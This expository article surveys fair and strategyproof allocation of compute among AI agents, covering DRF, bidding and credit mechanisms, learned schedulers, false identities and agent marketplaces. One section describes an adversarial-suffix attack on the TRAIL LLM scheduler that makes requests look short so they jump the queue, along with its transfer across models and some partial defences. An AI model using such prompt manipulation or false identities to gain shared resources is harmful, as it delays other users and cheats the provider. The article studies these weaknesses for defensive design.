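Most jobs need several resources at once, such as processors (CPUs) and memory, and the proportions differ between jobs. Dominant resource fairness (DRF), which Ghodsi and colleagues published in 2011, extends max-min fairness to such jobs. The scheduler calculates what fraction of the pool's CPUs and what fraction of its memory each agent holds. The larger fraction is the agent's dominant share. Whenever resources are free, the scheduler starts a task for the agent with the smallest dominant share.

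In an example from Ghodsi and colleagues, a cluster has 9 CPUs and 18 GB of memory. Each of agent A's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, and each of agent B's needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB. One of A's tasks takes 22% of the memory, and one of B's takes 33% of the CPUs.

| Step | Starts a task | A's dominant share | B's dominant share | CPUs used | Memory used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 22% | 0% | 1 | 4 GB |
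| 2 | B | 22% | 33% | 4 | 5 GB |
| 3 | A | 44% | 33% | 5 | 9 GB |
| 4 | B | 44% | 67% | 8 | 10 GB |
| 5 | A | 67% | 67% | 9 | 14 GB |

The CPUs then run out, with both agents at a dominant share of two thirds. If B claims to need 2 GB per task instead of 1, nothing changes, because its dominant resource is still the CPU. If it claims 9 GB, its dominant share reaches 50% after one task, and the memory runs out before B can start a second.

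Some plausible alternatives are easier to game. An economist might give each agent half of every resource and let them trade in a competitive market. If both report honestly, B gets 55% of the CPUs in this example. If B claims to need 2 GB per task, memory looks scarcer, A's memory-intensive tasks get less, and B gets 60% of the CPUs. A scheduler that tries to keep every resource busy is even easier to game. On a cluster with 100 CPUs and 100 GB, two agents each need 1 CPU and 2 GB per task. If one claims to need 2 CPUs and 2 GB, its tasks appear able to use all the CPUs and memory, so the scheduler favours it.

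Bonald and Roberts (2014), in *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance*, argue that DRF's strategyproofness is unimportant when jobs come and go at random, and that proportional fairness, a standard way of sharing network bandwidth, performs better. Proportional fairness maximises the product of the agents' allocations. For jobs like these, that gives the same result as the competitive market, so B's false claim would also succeed under proportional fairness. The disagreement is about whether users would find such lies and bother to use them. An agent that submits jobs all day can try many false reports with little effort, so relying on users not to bother looks riskier now than it did in 2014.

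### The price of strategyproofness

DRF leaves resources idle in order to keep agents from gaining by lying about their needs. *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (Lou and Luo, 2026) measures how much any strategyproof rule has to give up.

They describe an agent's needs relative to its dominant resource. In one of their examples, agent 1's needs are (1, 1/2) and agent 2's are (3/5, 1). If the two resources are GPU time and memory, agent 1 can use 0.5% of the memory for every 1% of the GPU time. An agent's utility is the fraction of its dominant resource that it can use. Each agent's needs are private.

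Lou and Luo call an allocation fair if every agent does at least as well as under an equal split of the resources, and no agent would prefer another's bundle. The fair allocation with the highest total utility gives agent 1 a utility of 4/7 and agent 2 a utility of 5/7. Agent 1 gets 4/7 of the GPU time and 2/7 of the memory, and agent 2 gets the remaining 3/7 of the GPU time and 5/7 of the memory.

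When a rule always picks this optimum, an agent can gain by lying. If agent 1 reports (1, 3/5), the old allocation no longer seems to fit into memory, and the new optimum gives each agent 5/8. Agent 2's smaller allocation frees 3/56 of the GPU time, which goes to agent 1. Agent 1 also receives 1/16 of the pool's memory, which it can't use.

DRF gives all $n$ agents the same dominant share, the largest one that fits:

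$$x^* = \frac{1}{\max_r \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{ir}}$$

Here $d_{ir}$ is agent $i$'s reported need for resource $r$. If both agents are honest, the reported needs add up to 8/5 for GPU time and 3/2 for memory, so $x^*$ is 5/8. If agent 1 lies, the reported needs add up to 8/5 for each resource, and $x^*$ is still 5/8.

| Rule | Agent 1's report | Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
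| Fair optimum | (1, 1/2), the truth | 4/7 | 5/7 | 9/7 |
| Fair optimum | (1, 3/5) | 5/8 | 5/8 | 5/4 |
| DRF | (1, 1/2), the truth | 5/8 | 5/8 | 5/4 |
| DRF | (1, 3/5) | 5/8 | 5/8 | 5/4 |

Under DRF, agent 1 gains nothing by lying, but the total is 5/4 instead of 9/7, a loss of just under 3%. In this case, DRF gives agent 1 what it could have got by lying under the other rule.

The loss can be much larger. If nine of ten agents need almost only GPU time and the tenth needs almost only memory, DRF stops when the GPU time runs out. Each agent then has a dominant share of about 11%, and almost 90% of the memory stays idle. Giving the tenth agent that memory would barely hurt the others and would raise total utility from about 1.1 to nearly 2. With more agents that mainly need GPU time, the ratio of the higher total to DRF's total approaches 2. In general, DRF's total can fall short of the fair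 optimum by a factor of $m$, the number of resource types.

Lou and Luo use a two-agent case to show why some loss is unavoidable under a strategyproof rule. The agents' needs for GPU time and memory are (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 1). Any rule that wastes nothing meets at least 2/3 of one agent's needs, say agent 2's. If agent 2 actually needed the same memory but hardly any GPU time, it could still report (1/2, 1) and get 2/3, so a strategyproof rule has to give it at least 2/3 for telling the truth. That leaves agent 1 short of memory, with at most 2/3 of its needs met, for a total of at most 4/3. If the true needs were known, a rule could meet half of agent 2's needs and nearly all of agent 1's, for a total close to 3/2. The strategyproof rule therefore falls short by a factor of at least 9/8.

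With two resource types, this loss shrinks as the number of agents $n$ grows. Lou and Luo's mechanism, Corrected Resource Balancing, is strategyproof and fair, and comes within a factor of $1 + 1/n$ of the fair optimum. It compares the loads on the two resources after subtracting a correction roughly equal to one agent's contribution, so that no agent can tilt the balance in its own favour. No mechanism with the same properties can guarantee a factor better than $1 + 1/(9n+6)$. On instances based on Google cluster records, the mechanism's average factor was 1.011 with 10 agents and 1.002 with 100.

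With three or more resource types, every deterministic strategyproof mechanism that gives each agent at least the value of an equal split can fall short of the achievable total by a factor of $m$, and randomizing doesn't help. A pool that allocates GPUs, memory and bandwidth could therefore lose up to two thirds of that total. This is a worst case, and the proof doesn't show that real workloads come near it. But no mechanism can improve on DRF's worst-case guarantee for such a pool without weakening fairness or strategyproofness.

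### Dividing in proportion to bids

Division in proportion to stated needs fails because a larger claim costs nothing. It works much better if agents have to pay what they state. This is the Kelly mechanism, named after the mathematician Frank Kelly, who studied it for computer networks in the 1990s. Each agent $i$ submits a bid $b_i$, pays it, and receives this amount of a resource of size $C$:

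$$x_i = C \, \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}$$

All agents therefore pay the same price per unit, which is the sum of the bids divided by $C$. If every agent were small enough to ignore its effect on that price, the resource would go to the agents that value it most. A large bidder can't ignore its effect, because bidding another dollar gets it a larger share but also raises the price of the hours it was already going to get.

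Suppose that the block of 100 GPU-hours from the earlier auction is now divisible, and that A, B and C value the whole block at 300, 240 and 150 dollars and any part of it in proportion. Write $v_i$ for an agent's value for the block and $s_i$ for the share it receives. An agent that can't gain by changing its bid satisfies

$$v_i (1 - s_i) = \sum_j b_j$$

so an agent with half of the block bids as if its value were half of what it is. Solving the three equations together gives the following equilibrium.

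| Agent | Value of the whole block | Bid | Hours received | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 74.70 | 53 | 84.10 |
| B | 240 | 58.10 | 41 | 40.70 |
| C | 150 | 8.30 | 6 | 0.50 |

If A raised its bid to 100 dollars, it would get 60 hours, but its gain would fall to about 80 dollars. The three agents' hours are worth 266 dollars in total, compared with 300 if A had the whole block, so shading costs 11% of the possible value.

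Ramesh Johari and John Tsitsiklis proved in 2004 that the loss in equilibrium never exceeds 25%, provided that extra units are never worth more to an agent than earlier ones. The worst case is one large bidder facing many small ones that value the resource half as much. If A faces many small agents that would each value the block at 150 dollars, A bids only enough to get half of it. The total value is then 150 + 75 = 225 dollars instead of 300. The bound assumes that agents find their equilibrium bids, which language models may not do.

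It also assumes that money has other uses. If agents bid credits that expire tonight, each agent bids everything it has, and the shares depend only on the budgets. Bids reveal something about need only if agents can save their credits for another night.

### Credits for repeated use

If each agent has a fixed supply of credits that must last many nights, it uses up some of them every time it exaggerates its needs. This also raises the risk that other agents will collude against an honest one, because they can spend their credits on blocking it.

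*Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (Lin, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) studies a single item that becomes available again in every round. Without money, there is no common scale for comparing how much different agents value the item, so the paper compares each agent only with itself. For an agent with a fair share of one third, ideal utility is what it would get from having the item in the third of the rounds in which it values the item most.

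Earlier work found that a simple auction with a minimum price can guarantee an agent half of its ideal utility. Suppose three agents share a block of compute for 300 nights. Each starts with 100 credits, and the minimum price is 2 credits a night. If B and C conspire against A, their 200 credits can buy at most 100 nights. They can't see which nights matter to A, so they take about a third of its 100 best nights. A can still win the remaining 67 or so, but its credits pay for only 50, which is half of the ideal. With many small agents, A's opponents hold almost all the credits and can take up to half of the nights, but A still gets about half of its ideal utility.

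The drawback of this protection is that, at 2 credits a night, all three agents together can buy only 150 of the 300 nights. Another rule, dynamic max-min fairness, offers the same guarantee without a minimum price. It gives the item to whichever interested agent has won least so far relative to its fair share. But behaviour under this rule is hard to predict, as Lin and colleagues found that even with two agents, it has no equilibrium in which each agent simply asks for the item whenever it values the item above a fixed level.

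Their own mechanism combines the guarantee with an equilibrium. Each agent gets enough credits to bid in roughly its fair share of the rounds, and each bid uses one credit whether or not it wins. If several agents bid, the mechanism picks one using probabilities fixed in advance for every possible group of bidders. In equilibrium, each agent's best plan is to bid in the rounds it values most, up to its fair share. An agent that overstates its need by bidding in every round runs out of credits early.

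If everyone follows the plan, an agent with any set of fair shares $\alpha_1, \ldots, \alpha_n$ around it gets at least this fraction of its ideal utility:

$$1 - \prod_{j=1}^{n} (1 - \alpha_j)$$

With three equal agents, this fraction is 19/27, or about 70%. On average, the item goes unused in 8 of every 27 rounds because all three stay out. With many small agents, the fraction falls towards 63%. No mechanism can guarantee more for every possible pattern of values. An agent that follows the plan still gets at least half of its ideal utility if all the others collude, even if they care only about hurting it.

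This protection differs from bribe-proofness. B can still pay C to hold back, but no such deal can push an honest A below half. The proof assumes that an agent's value in one round is independent of its values in other rounds. That doesn't fit a principal with a Friday deadline, who needs the GPUs more each night and might need them several nights running.

### Requests that arrive over time

A strategyproof auction can stop being strategyproof when the pool repeats it. Suppose the pool sells one block tonight and one tomorrow, each in a second-price auction, and each agent needs only one block. A values a block at $300 and B values one at $240. Both are present tonight and can wait until tomorrow. C arrives tomorrow and values a block at $150. If all three bid truthfully, A wins tonight and pays $240, and B wins tomorrow and pays $150.

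A does better by pretending to value tonight's block at only 100 dollars. B then wins tonight and leaves, so tomorrow A competes only with C and pays 150 dollars. This raises A's gain from 60 to 150 dollars.

Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*, study a version of the problem in which the provider has to accept or reject each job as soon as it arrives, without knowing what will come later. Each job has a value, a duration and a need for one or more resources, which only the job's owner knows. An owner could exaggerate the job's value or understate its duration to get it accepted.

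Honest reporting is a dominant strategy if two conditions hold. First, the acceptance rule must be monotone, so that reporting a higher value never hurts a job's chances, and reporting a longer duration or a larger resource need never helps them. Second, the mechanism must charge each accepted job its critical value, which is the lowest reported value at which the rule would have accepted it with everything else in the report unchanged.

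Suppose the rule would accept a six-hour job tonight at any reported value of $18 or more. An owner that values the job at $24 pays $18 whether it reports $24 or $100. An owner that values the job at $15 can get it accepted by reporting $20, but then pays $18 and loses $3. Claiming eight hours instead of six can't lower the price. Claiming four hours might, but the job would stop unfinished and the owner would have paid for nothing.

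The last step depends on unfinished work being worthless, so the proof doesn't cover the many training runs that save their progress regularly. In those runs, an agent could ask for four hours, save, and ask again.

A fixed formula can easily be monotone, but a rule that a neural network learns from experience usually isn't, so Dehghan and colleagues build the property into the network. It adds and compares the reported quantities using only weights that push in the permitted direction, so training can't make a longer job more acceptable. The weights on the time and on which machines are busy are unrestricted. To find the price, a program repeatedly narrows the range between a value the network rejects and one it accepts, and charges the upper end once the range is at most a millionth of a unit wide. It also tracks rounding errors, because a badly rounded price could make a longer job look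 cheaper than a shorter one.

The flexibility helps when the right decision depends on combinations of resources. In one test, low-value jobs needed one resource, and valuable jobs needed that resource plus a second one. While the second was busy, no valuable job could start, so the provider could safely accept a low-value one. When the second was free, rejecting the low-value job was often better. The test had two such pairs, and a linear rule can't handle both correctly because it applies the same occupancy weights to every job. The new mechanism achieved 97.8% of an upper bound on total value, compared with 93.8% for a learned linear rule and 89.0% for taking jobs in order of arrival. Where the decisions were simpler, linear rules and other monotone networks did as well or better.

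Networks without these safeguards were easy to exploit during training. Dehghan and colleagues found that, at the worst point, an owner could profit by lying in 43% of the situations they checked for an unconstrained network, and in 29% for one that was monotone only in value. By the end of training, they found no profitable lies for the unconstrained network, but it also charged nothing.

A pool could adopt the method without designing an allocation rule from scratch. A monotone network trained to imitate a simple hand-written rule achieved 97.5% of the bound after 261 seconds of training, compared with about six and a half hours for learning by trial and error. The hand-written rule doesn't have to be strategyproof, because the network and the payment guarantee that property.

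The guarantee assumes that the provider sees when each job arrives and that each owner takes part only once, so it doesn't cover A's trick of waiting for a cheaper night. An agent that submits jobs every day has further options, especially if the mechanism learns from its reports. Dehghan and colleagues describe an earlier mechanism that bases its payments on groups of past reports. With that mechanism, an agent that expects to return could report low values now to lower its later prices.

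### Schedulers that serve language models

Agents also compete for access to language models. The servers that run these models handle many requests at once, and a scheduler decides which request to admit next. The Virtual Token Counter, a scheduler that Ying Sheng and colleagues proposed in 2024, totals the tokens the server has processed for each client, giving output tokens more weight. It then admits the next request from the waiting client with the lowest total. When a client returns after a break, the scheduler raises its total to at least the lowest total among the active clients, so clients can't build up priority while idle.

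This is close to DRF's procedure, with tokens in place of dominant shares. It leaves little room for exaggeration, because the scheduler counts tokens as it processes them instead of using clients' estimates of how many they need. Padding a request only makes the client's total rise faster. The method does depend on identifying clients correctly, since a client with two accounts has two separate totals.

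Fairness between clients doesn't minimise average waiting time, which falls if short requests go first, because they can otherwise get stuck behind long ones. The length of an answer isn't known in advance, so some schedulers predict it from the prompt. That gives users a reason to make their requests look short.

Dai, Shahout and Sharif (2026), in *Jumping the Line*, attacked a scheduler of this kind called TRAIL. As the language model reads a prompt, a small network estimates the length of the answer from the model's internal state. The attack adds 20 tokens to the end of the prompt. A program repeatedly swaps these tokens and keeps the changes that lower the estimate most. On some models and tasks, this cut the predicted length by up to 83%, while answers to open-ended questions remained several hundred tokens long.

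In the serving tests, 5 attacking requests competed with 20 ordinary ones for a single GPU. The attacking requests finished up to 1.53 times as fast on average, though some of the gain came from shorter answers rather than from being served earlier. When the server could handle only 16 requests at once, a sizeable share of the ordinary requests took longer than before.

The attackers got faster service but worse answers. On a set of everyday instructions, a judge model had rated the answers of Llama-3-8B, the model in the serving tests, above reference answers 84% of the time. With the added tokens, this fell to 23%. The rates for three other models fell by 15 to 31 percentage points. Stopping the search early to make the attack milder made the answers even worse. Multiple-choice accuracy barely changed for three of the four models. The attack could therefore suit an agent that needs only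 a short answer, or a saboteur who wants to slow down everyone else, but not an agent that needs a good essay.

An attacker also needs detailed access to a model and its length predictor to find the tokens, but this may not have to be the model it attacks. Tokens that Dai and colleagues found using Llama-3-8B cut Mistral-7B's predicted lengths by 59% on average, while tokens found using Mistral-7B cut Llama-3-8B's by 25%.

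They tested two simple defences with 16 requests at a time. One raises any prediction below a minimum to that minimum, and the other rounds each prediction up to the end of a fixed interval. The third column gives the 95th-percentile slowdown for ordinary requests.

| Treatment of predictions | Attackers' speed-up | Slowdown of the worst-hit ordinary requests | Ordinary requests delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
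| None (comparison for minimum) | 1.43× | 1.35× | 37% |
| Minimum of 80 tokens | 1.36× | 1.26× | 27% |
| Minimum of 120 tokens | 1.20× | 1.22× | 59% |
| None (comparison for rounding) | 1.42× | 1.43× | 55% |
| Rounded up to intervals of 64 | 1.35× | 1.21× | 40% |
| Rounded up to intervals of 128 | 1.25× | 1.13× | 44% |

Both defences reduce the attackers' advantage, but neither removes it. The share of delayed requests differs by 18 percentage points between the two untreated rows, even though they describe the same conditions, so with only five workloads the last column is too noisy to rank the defences. Coarser predictions also make the scheduler less effective, because it can no longer distinguish fairly short requests from very short ones.

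Learned schedulers for ordinary computing jobs have a similar weakness. Dai and colleagues cite a 2022 study of Decima, a neural-network cluster scheduler, in which a user could sometimes get a job started earlier by misdescribing it.

Charging for priority gives users a reason to be honest about urgency, but they may still be able to cheat by changing the text of their requests. The auction that Harris and colleagues designed serves requests with the same opening text together, because the server can then process that text once. It ranks these groups by their average bid. Its guarantee of truthful bidding assumes that the text of each request is fixed, so it doesn't seem to rule out this kind of cheating. Suppose nine requests with the same long opening bid 10 dollars each, and a rival group bids 5 dollars each. An agent copies the opening into its own request and bids zero. The first group's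 average drops only to 9 dollars, so the agent's request still runs before the entire rival group. The agent pays nothing for its place, because the auction calculates each user's payment by comparing its bids with bids of zero. The agent would need to know the opening text and pay for the extra tokens. A provider could block the trick by grouping only requests from the same customer, but it would then have to process some text more than once.

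## Using false identities to gain a larger share

A scheduler that totals tokens separately for each account gives a client with two accounts two turns. Every rule that counts participants has this weakness. If ten users share a pool equally, each gets 10%. If one of them registers nine extra agents, that user gets ten of the 19 shares, or 53%, and the other nine users drop to about 5% each.

In what computer scientists call a Sybil attack, one party uses false identities to gain a larger share of a resource. Such attacks are much older than language models, but agents make them easier, because a program can run any number of copies of itself under different names and in different writing styles. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could find only about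 17,000 human principals behind them, or one for every 88 agents. Running many agents isn't an attack in itself, but if every agent got an equal share, whoever registered the most agents would get the most.

Lotteries and votes are vulnerable too. When A and C drew lots for a slot, A could improve its chances by paying B to enter too. With false identities, A can enter under ten names without B's help and have a ten in eleven chance of winning. On a panel that anyone can join, an attacker can outvote nine honest members by registering ten false ones. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) describes essentially the best voting rule for two options that gives nobody a reason to vote twice. If the vote is unanimous, that option wins. Otherwise a coin flip decides, so an option with a hundred votes against one wins only half the time.

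### Two names in a VCG auction

A second name can help an agent even in an auction, which goes by bids instead of counting heads. It doesn't help when the pool sells a single block at the second-highest bid, because a second bid from the same agent can only raise the price that agent pays. But *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) showed that a bidder can profit from a second name in a VCG auction of several items.

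Suppose the pool is selling two GPU blocks. Bidder A values each block at 6 dollars and both at 12. Bidder B's job needs both blocks and is worth 8 dollars. Under VCG, each winner pays the loss it causes the other bidders, so if A bids under one name, it wins both blocks and pays 8 dollars.

Now A enters under two names, bidding 6 under each for a different block. Without the first name's bid, both blocks would go to B, for a value of 8. With it, the other participants get a value of 6, all from the bid under A's second name. A therefore pays only 2 dollars under the first name and, by the same calculation, 2 under the second, for a total of 4. The payments are low because the mechanism counts A's other name as a separate participant, whose reported gain of 6 offsets most of B's loss of 8.

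A bidder can gain even when its job is worth less, by exaggerating under both names. Agent C's job also needs both blocks, but is worth only 5 dollars. If C bids 8 dollars for one block under each name, it wins both. Everyone else, including C's other name, gets a total reported value of 8 dollars whether or not a given name takes part. Neither name seems to cause any loss, so C pays nothing, and the blocks go to a job worth 5 dollars instead of one worth 8.

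| Bidder | Bids | Payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (values the pair at 12) | 12 for the pair, under one name | 8 | 4 |
| A | 6 for each block, under two names | 2 + 2 | 8 |
| C (values the pair at 5) | 5 for the pair, under one name | loses to B | 0 |
| C | 8 for each block, under two names | 0 + 0 | 5 |

C's attack is risky if C doesn't know what its rivals will bid. If a fourth agent bids 7 dollars for either block, C still wins both blocks under its two names, but it pays 7 dollars for each and loses 9 dollars overall.

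Attackers can also abandon a false name after winning with it. In an example from Conitzer and Yokoo, one bidder offers 100 dollars for two items together and another offers 40 for the first item alone. The attacker wants only the second item, which it values at 20, so an honest bid would lose. It bids 60 for the second item under its main name and 100 for the first under a false one, and wins both. It never pays the 40 dollars owed under the false name, and it gets the second item for nothing under its main name. A deposit of more than 20 dollars, forfeited for non-payment, would make this unprofitable. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) studies auctions that must withstand this kind of attack as well.

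Yokoo and colleagues also show that VCG is safe if a new group of bidders never adds more to the total value when other bidders are already present than when those others are absent. Identical blocks meet this condition if each extra block is worth no more to an agent than the one before. The condition fails when jobs need several blocks at once, as B's job and many large training runs do.

### Auctions that make a second name useless

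A mechanism is false-name-proof if bidding truthfully under one name is a dominant strategy even for participants who could use several. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no false-name-proof auction of several items can always give the items to the bidders who value them most.

The two GPU blocks illustrate the proof. Suppose two agents each want one block and value it at 6 dollars, while B still values the pair at 8. An efficient auction gives each of the two agents a block. Either agent would still win if it valued its block at just over 2 dollars, so a strategyproof auction can't charge it more than about 2. A single agent that values each block at 6 could pose as these two agents and pay at most about 4 in total, so a false-name-proof auction can't charge it more than that under its own name.

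Next, take an agent that values each block at 3 dollars and the pair at 6. An efficient auction must give the blocks to B. But if this agent claims to value each block at 6, it can get both for about 4 dollars and gain 2. The auction would reward lying, so it can't be both efficient and false-name-proof.

One simple false-name-proof auction sells all the items as a single lot to the highest bidder, at the second-highest bid. A bidder can't split its bid between two names because nobody can buy part of the lot. *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms* (Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues, 2010) shows that with $m$ items this auction guarantees only $1/m$ of the highest possible total value. For example, if ten agents each value a different item at 99 dollars and an eleventh values all ten together at 100, the eleventh gets everything, and the total value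 is 100 dollars instead of 990.

Under mild assumptions, no deterministic false-name-proof auction can guarantee more than $2/(m+1)$ of the best total value, where $m$ is the number of blocks. For ten blocks, that is 18%. Iwasaki and colleagues designed an auction that reaches this limit when each bidder wants only one particular bundle. These are worst cases, and if only total value matters, it might be better to keep VCG and tolerate some false names. VCG still achieves a fixed fraction of the best total in equilibrium if the blocks are only moderately more valuable together than apart.

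### Why identities are hard to tell apart

A pool could instead try to make sure that each participant has only one name. Douceur argues in *The Sybil Attack* that computers that know each other only through messages can't do this without a trusted authority, except under unrealistic conditions.

Two identities can directly prove they are separate only by doing something together that one participant couldn't do alone. For example, the pool could send each identity a different puzzle that takes one GPU a minute to solve, and allow a minute for the answer. It must test everyone at the same time, or an attacker could solve the puzzles one after another with the same hardware. But the puzzle also has to be easy enough for the least powerful honest user. If that user has one GPU, an attacker with 64 can pass as 64 users.

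Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem of false identities. If a newcomer needs five members to vouch for it, an attacker that gets five identities through the test can use them to admit as many more as it likes. And if members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with minimal hardware can show each group of members a different identity.

Under a resource test, participants can obtain identities in proportion to their computing power. If the pool's GPUs are then divided equally among identities, the participants who already have the most hardware get the largest shares.

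Checks designed for websites do little to prevent false identities. Conitzer and Yokoo note that a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, can't stop someone from opening a few accounts by hand. In a market for agents, it would also shut out legitimate participants. A limit on accounts per internet address has to be generous, because many users can share one address.

### False identities in agent marketplaces

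The best measurements come from ERC-8004, a standard for registering and reviewing AI agents on blockchains. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to May 2026. Depending on the blockchain, only 3 to 15% of agents had a valid registration file that listed a service. The standard forbids owners from reviewing their own agents, but it checks only the account's address, so owners can still do so from another account.

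To find false reviewers, Xiong and colleagues looked for accounts whose first money came from the same source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviewed agents with no reviews left after removing the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of raising an agent's score above 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

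A company that funds accounts for genuine customers could trigger the same flag, so the figure in the first row may be too high. But the largest groups also gave many agents the same scores and labels, which suggests automation. Some flagged reviews were unflattering. Among agents that kept some reviews, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The study doesn't establish whether anyone lost money because of a false review.

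The low cost of manipulation is easier to verify, because a single top rating is enough to change the median agent's score. On Base, the median agent had received 70 cents in payments, about 259 times the cost of changing its score.

False sellers did less well in a simulation in which buyers could judge the goods. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) modelled a used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers, all language-model agents. One operator controlled three, six or nine of the sellers and used them to pass off poor cars as better ones. When a seller's share of positive reviews fell below 30%, the operator replaced that seller with a new identity whose share started at 80%.

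The operator took less than 5% of revenue with three false sellers and 10 to 17% with nine, depending on the buyers' model. With nine, it controlled 75% of the sellers, so an equal-shares rule would have given it 75% of revenue. Honest sellers may still have suffered, because purchase attempts fell from about ten per round to six as the number of false sellers rose from three to nine. Some of that drop was to be expected, since only three sellers had decent cars left to offer. Instructing buyers to compare each car's price, description and seller rating cut the operator's revenue share by about 30% when it controlled six sellers. Each result comes from only three runs.

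### What another identity costs

Defences can be compared by how much they add to the price of an identity. Suppose the ten users with equal shares divide 100 GPU-hours a night, and each GPU-hour is worth $3.49. A user who creates nine false identities gains about 43 extra hours a night, worth $149.

| Defence | Cost of one more identity |
|---|---|
| Refundable deposit of $500 | About 7 cents a night in lost interest, at 5% a year |
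| Verified principals | Setting up or borrowing another legal entity |
| Proof of personhood | Whatever another person charges to lend their proof |
| Shares tied to payment | Almost nothing, but it brings no extra share |

Nine deposits would cost the attacker only 62 cents a night, so they deter false identities only if the pool can detect those identities and keep the deposits. A nonrefundable fee would work without detection, but it would have to be at least $28.55 a night, the amount the attacker gains from the first false identity. Honest users would also have to pay that fee, for a share worth $34.90.

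Verifying identities can let the pool allocate shares by principal instead of by agent. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying each agent to a verified legal entity, with cryptographic proof of the verification. Verifying each agent separately isn't enough, since *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists as a threat a swarm of agents that all have valid identities. The pool has to give each principal one share, however many agents it runs. Even then, a company with many subsidiaries may be able to claim several shares.

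The pool may not need to verify everyone. In *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, Conitzer proposes checking only selected groups of bids and discarding some if they come from the same participant. In the VCG example, checking the two winning names would be enough. If the pool discarded one of A's bids of 6, the other would lose to B's 8.

Proof of personhood certifies that each account belongs to a different human. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng et al., 2026) objects that such a proof doesn't measure the quality of an agent's service. That matters for reviews but not for equal shares, which only require counting people. A bigger problem for the pool is that someone who doesn't need GPUs could effectively be bribed to lend their proof to an attacker for less than the $34.90 their share is worth.

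Tying shares to payment removes the reason to create false identities. When the pool divided its block in proportion to bids, A's bid of $74.70 bought 53 hours, and splitting it into ten bids of $7.47 under different identities would have bought the same total. However, richer users get more. Giving every user the same number of free credits would correct this, but it would restore the incentive to create false identities, since each one would collect credits too.

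Payments can also make reviews harder to fake. Ramji and colleagues rate sellers for a buyer by tracing payments from the sellers it already pays to their other customers, and then to the sellers those customers pay. An attacker can move money between its own accounts for little more than a transaction fee, but its false buyers have to pay honest sellers to enter this network. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what the buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% for a method that only counts shared customers. This can still be cheap because agent payments are so small. The average buyer in the full data set had spent about $37 in five months.

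*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits the damage from false accounts without trying to identify them. Each agent sets a limit on how much money it will trust others with, and a payment to a stranger goes through only if a chain of agents who trust one another has enough unused trust to cover it. If honest agents extend a total of 20 dollars of trust to an attacker's accounts, they never have more than 20 dollars at risk at once, and a bad review permanently uses up the trust behind that payment. In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, the amount at risk stayed within the limit. However, approving a typical payment costs 4 to 21 cents, which is more than the payment itself in much of this market. The median payment in Ramji and colleagues' data was one cent.

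## Steering which agent or seller gets the task

A seller using just one name can take work from better rivals if it influences the agent that chooses. Suppose agent A's principal needs a dataset cleaned and lets A hire another agent to do it. A searches a directory, reads some of the profiles it finds, asks a few sellers for offers and accepts one. Sellers write their own profiles, which can contain false claims or commands aimed at A. If the list of results is long, the best seller may be too far down for A to read its profile. If A accepts the first offer it receives, the fastest seller gets the job, even if a better offer arrives a second later.

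### A simulated market of agents

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested this whole process in a simulation that Microsoft released that October. Language-model agents represented the customers and the businesses, which were Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in another. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive proposals and pay.

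A purchase had value only if it met every requirement, in which case it was worth twice the average price of the items. If a customer's items cost $20 on average, the customer gained $22 by buying them for $18 from the right restaurant, but lost $18 by paying the same price at a restaurant without the required outdoor seating.

The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open-weight models. When the market gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Results were worse when agents had to search for themselves, but the proprietary models still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right items.

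### The advantage of answering first

Agents rarely waited to compare proposals. *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's web summary of the study, gives the shares of purchases by the order in which proposals arrived.

| Model | First proposal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
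| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that responds first. The exact multiple is uncertain because the percentages look like fractions of about 15 purchases per model, so a single purchase can make the difference between 0% and 6.7%. But every model that bought anything favoured the first proposal. Even GPT-4.1, the most balanced model, chose the first proposal 4.5 times as often as the third in the contractor market.

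It is less clear how much taking the first offer cost customers. A separate test of list position used three identical businesses. If the proposal test did too, taking the first offer did no harm, and the result shows only that the agents didn't wait to compare offers. In a real market with different prices, the same habit would let a seller charge more by answering faster.

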